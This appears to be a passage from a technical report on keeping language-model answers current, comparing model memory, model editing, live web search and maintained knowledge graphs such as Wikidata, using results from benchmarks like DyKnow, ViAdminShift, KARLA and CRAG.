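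Counting sources gives little protection against errors when the sources copy one another. If five pages each have a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.03% if they were written independently, but 20% if four of them copied the fifth. AutoVU-KG made its choice for LISI partly because the same name appeared on several pages, which is good evidence only if those pages didn't copy one another.

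Wikidata's imports from Wikipedia created a form of this problem before chatbots. Most of the 683 bot requests that Farda-Sarbas, Nest and Müller-Birn (2019) studied were for adding data from internal sources, especially Wikipedia. Adam and Kliegr's web searches exclude Wikipedia, which they use in a separate version of their method. Excluding it also makes such a loop less likely, but a search filter can't remove every site that copies from Wikipedia.

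Open Future's *Wikimedia the commons and the new AI knowledge loop* (2026) questions whether Wikimedia's projects can last if AI systems use their content without giving anything back. If the projects had fewer editors, errors that passed from them into AI output and back again would be more likely to go unnoticed.

The best protection against errors is to trace each value to the source responsible for the fact, such as the company itself or a government register. An update system should record the source page and the date it was read, so that an editor can later find every statement that came from a bad source.

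### Rules on bots and AI edits

Wikidata requires a bot's operator to describe the task and request permission. A system like AutoVU-KG would need this approval before it could edit on its own. Editors approve the task rather than each edit, so the process suits a few hundred requests better than millions of individual changes. They would need to know the system's error rate on ordinary entries, which a test set with half its facts outdated doesn't provide.

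English Wikipedia has stricter rules for text. In March 2026 its editors banned content generated by language models from new and existing articles (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). An earlier guideline had banned only articles generated from scratch. Editors may still use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing if they review the result and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use machine translation from other language editions under certain conditions.

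Those rules apply to English Wikipedia's articles, not to Wikidata's statements, and would be hard to enforce on Wikidata. Wikipedia's editors can often recognise AI-written text by its style, and since September 2026 the editing software has warned users who paste text that contains hidden data from a chatbot. A Wikidata value such as "Mark Carney" looks the same whether a person or a model entered it. Requiring a source and a label for every automated edit would probably be more useful for Wikidata than a ban that nobody could enforce.

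### Google's automatic Knowledge Graph

Google has relied on automatic upkeep for years. According to its *About knowledge panels*, software generates the fact boxes in Google's search results from sources across the web and from partners' data on subjects such as films and music. People still help find errors, which anyone can report through a feedback link.

Google's knowledge graph reportedly lost 10% of its entries for people overnight in November 2026. According to *Google's November Knowledge Graph update dropped 10% of person entities overnight* (Barnard, 2026), most of the lost entries were ambiguous or poorly defined, and established identities survived. The count could be right, but it is not an independent measurement. Barnard is a consultant whose company, Kalicube, sells services to clients who want to improve how Google presents them, so he benefits commercially if people worry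 about disappearing from the graph.

The same company, Kalicube, also publishes the *Knowledge Graph Sensor*, which lists 5 November 2026 as a day of major changes, based on a sample of 6,000 names. An earlier article in the trade publication Search Engine Land shows that the long-term tracking relies on Kalicube's proprietary software, so outsiders can't repeat the count as they could with Wikidata, where anyone can download old copies and compare them.

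If the figure is right, the 10% of entries removed were not necessarily outdated. Removing an ambiguous entry prevents wrong answers about two people if the entry mixes them up, but it creates a coverage gap if the entry describes a real person who is not well known. An earlier update, in 2023, tripled the number of entries for people, according to Search Engine Land. Software that can make changes this large can also spread a mistake just as widely before anyone reports it.

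Automatic upkeep also depends on sources that other people maintain. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Is Losing A Knowledge Graph Source* reports that the CIA World Factbook, a free reference work on the world's countries, has disappeared. Google once named it as a public source for its graph, along with Freebase and Wikipedia. Freebase has also closed, so the only one of the three left is Wikipedia, which volunteers maintain.

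## When is a maintained graph better than web search or retraining?

If a language model can find the right value on the web and enter it in a graph, it could also give that value directly to the user. A developer who wants current answers can rely on what the model learned in training, update the model, have it search the web for each question, or have it query a maintained graph.

| Source of the fact | Delay | Cost of an update | Coverage | Traceability | Typical error |
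|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model memory | Until users get a newly trained model | No separate cost, but a new model is very expensive | Broad, and best for famous subjects | None | States an old value confidently |
| Edited or retrained model | Time to prepare, train and test | Training examples, computing and fresh tests | Only the facts somebody selects | A log of changes at best | Spoils other facts |
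| Live web search | Until a page reports the change and the search engine finds it | Nothing per update, but a fee for every question | Broadest for public facts | A link to a page | Uses an old page or the wrong person of the same name |
| Maintained graph | Until an editor enters the change, plus any delay in the copy | One check and one edit, which serve all later questions | Only what somebody has entered | A statement, its edit history and sometimes a source | Gives a neglected value or a partial list that looks complete |

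### What models remember

In *DyKnow*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2024) made an early measurement of how outdated models' knowledge is. They asked 24 models for 130 current facts, such as heads of government, athletes' teams and company chief executives, and compared the answers with Wikidata as it stood on 18 December 2023. Wikidata also lists former values, so they could tell an outdated answer from one that had never been right.

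GPT-4 did best, with 80% of its answers correct, 13% outdated and 7% wrong. GPT-2, from 2019, got 26% right and 42% outdated. A model earned credit if any of three wordings of a question produced the current answer, which inflated some models' scores. Averaged over the wordings, GPT-4 scored 77%, but the basic version of Llama 3 fell from 57% to 37%. These models are all old, and the test covered only the largest economies, the biggest companies and star athletes, where models are most accurate.

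A November 2026 test found a different problem in recent models, which often learn a new fact but still give the old one. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished its districts and replaced 10,035 local units, here called wards, with 3,321. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) asked 67 models which province various old addresses now belong to. When the question mentioned the reform, 20 models named the new province for at least half of the wards whose province had changed its name.

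Phan and Nguyen then asked those 20 models the same questions without mentioning the reform. Fourteen of them named only the new province at most 11% of the time. When the question began with a phrase such as "as of" and a recent month, six of the 20 models got every answer right. These models had learned the new fact in training, but a user who asked in the ordinary way would usually have got the old one. This may be because the training data contain far more text about the old map.

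Some of the models were more helpful than these scores suggest. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the new province alone in only 2% of its answers but mentioned it in 86%, usually after the old one. The questions also named abolished districts, so they could reasonably be read as being about the old map. When Phan and Nguyen used wards' new names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 put the new province first in 85% to 93% of answers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash didn't improve in this way, and still gave the old province 82% of the time for ward names that had also existed before the reform.

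Models were also less accurate on the details than on the main change. Even when the question mentioned the reform, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right new ward for 65% of the renamed wards tested, and GPT-6 for 40%. A graph built from the official conversion table would contain the new ward for all of them.

### Changing the model

A developer can try to correct a model's memory without training a new model. Mousavi and colleagues tested four editing methods on facts that older models had got wrong. ROME and MEMIT change selected numbers inside the model, but ROME edits one fact at a time while MEMIT edits many at once. SERAC keeps new facts in a separate memory and tries to recognise when a question needs one. IKE puts the correct fact in the prompt with some worked examples.

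A follow-up, *LLMs as Repositories of Factual Knowledge* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2025), also gave the models a document that contained the answer. The scores below combine success on the original question and on rewordings of it.

| Model | Outdated facts | ROME | MEMIT | SERAC | IKE | Right document supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54 | 17% | 33% | 4% | 49% | 6% |
| GPT-J | 60 | 11% | 83% | 0% | 97% | 18% |
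| Llama 2 Chat | 48 | 4% | 77% | 36% | 18% | 88% |
| Mistral Instruct | 41 | 0% | 0% | not supported | 92% | 99% |

MEMIT worked fairly well on two models but left Mistral unable to produce meaningful text. IKE gives the model the right answer each time, much as a graph lookup would, so its high scores are not evidence for editing. Supplying the answer isn't always enough, since GPT-J scored only 18% even when given the right document. The two models trained to follow instructions used the document much better, and all current chatbots have had that kind of training.

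Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, can damage a model's knowledge of facts that nobody meant to change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, tested this on four models with between 2 and 31 billion parameters. For each fact they changed, they trained the model on 150 questions about the new value and 500 others meant to protect the rest of its knowledge. They then retested it on facts it had previously answered correctly, up to five links from the changed fact in a graph of Wikipedia facts.

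About 36% of the rechecked answers had become wrong. Facts whose answers were widely mentioned entities were affected most, although rehearsing a small set of such facts during training reduced the damage. The new values were deliberately false, such as Lyon as the capital of France, which may disturb a model more than real updates would. Even a much smaller rate of damage would matter, because a developer would have to retest the model after every batch of changes.

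### An edit to the graph takes effect at once

*KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) directly compares graph updates with retraining. It trains a model to write a short query whenever the model is about to state a fact. Software looks up the answer in a graph and inserts it into the sentence, and the model continues from there. The graph was Yago, whose current version draws mainly on Wikidata.

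The KARLA paper simulated an update by giving each of 400 entities all the facts of another entity of the same type. Paris, for example, could get London's population and area. On 1,072 questions about the altered facts, KARLA gave the new value 96.1% of the time with no further training. Ordinary models fine-tuned on the new facts needed hundreds of training steps to reach acceptable scores.

A few hundred steps don't take long on a small model. The bigger burden is that the developer has to write training examples, run the training and test the result for every batch of changes. Editing the graph requires none of this. KARLA does need training at the start, and again if the graph gains a new type of property.

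Crespin and colleagues also tried the more usual method of putting the graph's facts about an entity into the prompt. A model of the same size gave the new value 87.3% of the time, with a rate of 89.1% for the least popular quarter of entities and only 77.8% for the most popular quarter. In some cases the model output a value it had memorized instead of the one in the prompt. In others it output a number that matched neither the graph nor the real world.

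That pattern is worrying because people presumably ask most about popular subjects. KARLA still scored 95.6% on them because its software inserts the value directly. However, the model had only 4 billion parameters, and the altered facts were absurd. It is reasonable for a model to reject the claim that Paris has London's population, and it might accept a new prime minister more readily.

KARLA would also need changes before it could answer from Wikidata. If a property has several values, the software picks one at random, so a question about a country's prime minister could return a former one. The query would have to use ranks or end dates to select the current value.

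### How well does search find new facts?

*LIVESEARCHBENCH* (2025) tests whether models can find facts newer than their training. Its software compares two snapshots of Wikidata, collects new or changed statements, and turns them into questions. It uses a SPARQL query to confirm that each question has exactly one answer. One set of 300 questions comes from changes between May and August 2025, and another from changes between September and December 2021. Half the questions in each set ask for a single fact, and the rest require combining several clues.

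The table shows average scores across the three levels of difficulty for Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model tested.

| Method | 2021 questions | 2025 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 20.9% | 7.0% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 52.8% | 26.6% |
| Model trained to search (Search-R1) | 54.8% | 28.4% |

Retrieval roughly quadrupled the score on the 2025 questions, but the model still missed more than 70% of them. That result may overstate the weakness of search, because some of the questions could be about old facts. The software checks when a statement entered Wikidata, not when the fact became true. If an editor added a nineteenth-century painter's birthplace in June 2025, the software could turn it into a "new" question. In the earlier sample of edits to footballers' entries, late additions like this far outnumbered real changes.

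The 2025 questions may therefore be hard partly because they concern obscure subjects. *LIVESEARCHBENCH* notes that its single-fact questions tend to be about rare or newly added entities with little coverage in search indexes. The largest model tested has only 14 billion parameters, the methods could use at most three passages, and correct answers were marked wrong if they were worded slightly differently. The scores are a poor guide to what a leading model with live search can do now. They also can't show whether Wikidata is better than search, because the answer key came from Wikidata.

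### What CRAG found with both sources

*CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is a test that gives systems both web pages and a graph. It has 4,409 questions about finance, sport, music, films and general knowledge, with up to 50 saved web pages for each question. The graph contains 2.6 million entities, which systems can search through 38 ready-made functions, such as one that returns a company's share price history.

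The next table gives results for GPT-4 Turbo.

| Sources available | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 13.5% | 53.0% |
| Five web pages | 35.9% | 28.2% | 35.9% |
| Five web pages and the graph | 41.3% | 25.1% | 33.6% |
| Fifty web pages and the graph | 43.6% | 30.1% | 26.3% |

Adding the graph to five web pages raised the share of correct answers by about five percentage points and slightly reduced the share of wrong ones. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the graph's facts being brief and precise. The graph also filled gaps in the search results, since the saved pages contained the answer to about 93% of the questions that people had written from web pages but only 74% of those that came from the graph.

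Yang and colleagues sorted the questions by how fast the answer changes. About 10% of the answers change within seconds, as share prices do, and 13% change up to once a day, as game schedules do. Another 23% change up to once a year, and 54% never change. Systems did much worse on the two fastest-changing groups, as did the five commercial products they tested.

This doesn't show that a graph helps most with changing facts. The breakdown compares models that had no sources with models that had both web pages and the graph, so it doesn't isolate the graph's contribution. The researchers also collected the pages and the graph data at the time they asked the fast-changing questions. CRAG therefore tests a fully up-to-date graph, and one that volunteers had neglected would do worse. For share prices, CRAG's graph is more like a commercial data feed than Wikidata.

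A newer paper, *DynaRAG* (Liang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), reports a larger overall benefit. Its system searches web pages first and uses the graph's functions only if the pages seem insufficient. With Llama 3 70B, it answered 29.1% of CRAG questions correctly from web pages alone and 41.0% when it could also use the graph, while wrong answers fell from 25.3% to 22.1%. The paper says the system does much better on changing facts but gives only overall scores.

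Access to a graph is of little use if the model can't query it well. *KERAG* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B failed to answer more than 55% of CRAG's questions when they could write their own queries to the graph. The winning systems in a public contest based on CRAG answered 40% to 65% of questions correctly and about 20% incorrectly.

*WeKnow-RAG* (2024) describes a system that chooses between a knowledge graph and web search by subject. For general encyclopaedic questions, where facts rarely change, it uses the graph first and skips the full web search. It also uses the graph first for music and films, but updates it periodically. This rule makes sense if nobody can keep the graph current, but it leaves the graph with the facts that models are most likely to get right without it.

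### The case for doing without a general graph

The results for AutoVU-KG, the update system described earlier, are also some of the best evidence against relying on Wikidata. For company chief executives, a live query to Wikidata would have been right at most 54% of the time, while the models with web search were right at least 87% of the time. The gap was similar for heads of international organisations. The models tested were small or old, and current ones should do better.

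Search is also often cheaper, because nobody pays to check facts that no one asks about. At the prices in that test, one search and answer cost about three cents, while a check by a person cost $2.25 in the earlier estimate. If a person checks a company director's entry once a year, the entry is cheaper than search only if people ask about it more than 75 times a year. With a one-minute check at 12 cents, the threshold falls to four times a year, which is probably still more often than people ask about most of Wikidata's statements.

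Simple questions may not need a graph's structure either. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) found that ordinary text retrieval was enough for them, and that adding a graph could make answers worse by bringing in redundant material. Graphs helped with questions that link several concepts. Software built these graphs from documents, so the results concern the value of structure, not of volunteers' upkeep.

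For a single public fact, such as who runs a large company, a developer with a capable model and live search has little reason to prefer Wikidata's value, except to save time or money on very common questions. But the chatbot would still rely on graphs indirectly, because search engines use them to work out which person or place a question refers to. A developer who stores search results with their sources and dates, to avoid paying for the same search twice, has also begun to build a small graph.

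### Where a graph still has an advantage

#### Counts and complete lists

A search engine returns the pages that best match a question, but there may be no page that lists every answer. A graph query can collect every matching statement in the graph and count them. *UltRAG* (2026) reports results for the WebQSP questions, many of which have several right answers. GPT-5 gave at least one right answer to 73% of the questions but found only 54% of the right answers on average. Four earlier systems that use the graph found 71% to 78% of them.

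The comparison favours those systems because they use Freebase, the source of WebQSP's unreliable answer key. A better test would use hand-checked lists and give a leading model live search. The graph's advantage also holds only where its coverage is good, as it is for members of a national parliament.

#### Identifiers

A web search starts from a name, and many things share names. In Vietnam, 43% of the old wards had the same name as at least one other ward, and one name occurred 34 times. An official code or a Wikidata number identifies a single ward. It also lets software combine records from different databases without guessing whether two similar names mean the same place. An identifier is useful even if some facts attached to it are old, so a system could use Wikidata to identify the company a user means and the company's website to find its chief executive.

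#### Provenance

Search gives the user a link, which is often enough. But a model can cite a page and still answer from memory, as models did when they ignored values in the KARLA experiment. When software inserts the value from the graph, it can mark which words came from which statement. In KARLA's test texts, 22% of the text came directly from Yago this way. The marking shows where the system got a value, but the value may still be wrong, and if the statement has no reference, the user can't trace it beyond the graph.

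#### Private data

A public search engine can't retrieve a firm's suppliers, contracts or internal job titles. Retraining a model on them would be slow, and the model might then reveal them to the wrong person. The staff who already record these facts can keep a private graph current, and software can control who sees each fact. This is a reason for a firm to maintain its own data, but not for maintaining a general graph such as Wikidata. An ordinary database would work as well if most questions concern one record at a time. A graph is more useful when questions follow links between records, such as which products depend on a supplier that another company has just bought.

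### Fetching a live value and giving the model a date

Whichever source a developer chooses, the most direct way for the system to reduce outdated answers is to fetch the current value when it replies. In ViAdminShift, seven small models that lacked information about the reform answered 71% to 98% of questions correctly when given a passage written after the reform, compared with about a third without a passage.

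The system also has to detect when it needs a live value. DynaRAG scores how well the web pages match the question and uses the graph only if the best score is too low. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that an old page can pass this test, in which case the system never looks for the newer value. For facts that change, fetching the live value every time would be safer.

Where the date appears in the prompt matters a great deal. Many developers put today's date in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. When Phan and Nguyen did this with 12 models that knew about the reform, with step-by-step reasoning turned off, ten still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of answers. Offering models a tool to look up the date was no better, because five of the six tested never used it.

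Adding "as of" and the date to the question itself worked better, especially with reasoning turned on. Seven of the eight models then never answered with only the old province. Software could add those words automatically, but this would need testing on facts that have not changed, because the date also led Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 to wrongly place some unaffected wards in a neighbouring province.

The answer can also include a date, for example "Mark Carney, in office since March 2025, according to Wikidata on 5 December 2026". The user can then see how old the information could be, but not whether anyone has checked it recently. Phan and Nguyen tested dates given to models, so their results don't show whether a date in the answer makes people more careful.

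### Warning about facts that change often

A warning on every answer would soon become easy to ignore. The earlier freshness formula can be used to choose which answers need one. Under that formula, the chance that a value has changed t years after its last check is 1 − e^(−λt). If a football coach lasts two years on average, a coach's name last checked six months ago has a 22% chance of being out of date.

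If a developer wants a warning once that chance exceeds 10%, the warning should start after 0.105/λ years, which is 77 days for the coach and 154 days for an office that changes hands every four years. A birthplace would never need a warning. For offices with fixed terms, the warning can start at the next scheduled election or handover instead. These thresholds are calculated from the formula, and a developer would still have to test whether users act on the warning.

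### Checking a second source

A second source helps only if it is independent and current. If two sources are each out of date on 10% of questions, independently of each other, both will be out of date on only 1%. But their answers will differ on 18% of questions, and the system needs a way to choose between them.

Leaving that decision to a weak model can lead to outdated answers. When Phan and Nguyen gave the seven small models only a new passage, 2% to 19% of their answers were outdated. When they added an old passage from the same type of source, 14% to 30% were outdated, and dating the passages lowered the rate by at most four percentage points. Given both passages, five models that already knew about the reform gave outdated answers at most 5% of the time. Some of those models were also larger, which may partly explain the difference.

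It is probably safer for software to compare the values from the live graph and the official website before the model sees them. If they match, the system can answer. If they don't, it can use the value from the body responsible for the fact, or show both values with their dates.

### Saying "I don't know"

CRAG's automatic scoring, like Pham and Tran's, takes off a point for a wrong answer but not for "I don't know". By this measure, GPT-4 Turbo did best with no sources. It scored 20.0 out of 100 from memory, 7.7 with five web pages, and 16.2 with the pages and the graph. The web pages raised its correct answers by only 2.4 percentage points but more than doubled its wrong ones, mostly because it answered questions it had declined to answer from memory.

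Among the commercial products in the 2024 test, ChatGPT Plus declined only 2% of questions but got 25% wrong, while Meta's system declined 22% and got 16% wrong. DynaRAG shows a similar tradeoff. Simply giving Llama 3 70B the web pages led to wrong answers on 43% of questions and no answer on 23%. DynaRAG with the graph cut wrong answers to 22% but declined 37% of questions.

Developers can also train a model to decline to answer. *Honest AI* (2024) describes small models fine-tuned to say "I don't know". In one part of the CRAG contest, the team's system came first on questions that rest on a false assumption, such as one about a rap album that Taylor Swift never made.

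A model's doubt is less useful for catching outdated facts, because an old value can seem certain. Most of the old provinces in ViAdminShift came with no hint that anything had changed. The software around the model therefore has to account for the age of the evidence. If its only source is a September 2024 copy of Wikidata, it can still truthfully say that Justin Trudeau was Canada's prime minister then and that it can't confirm who holds the office now.
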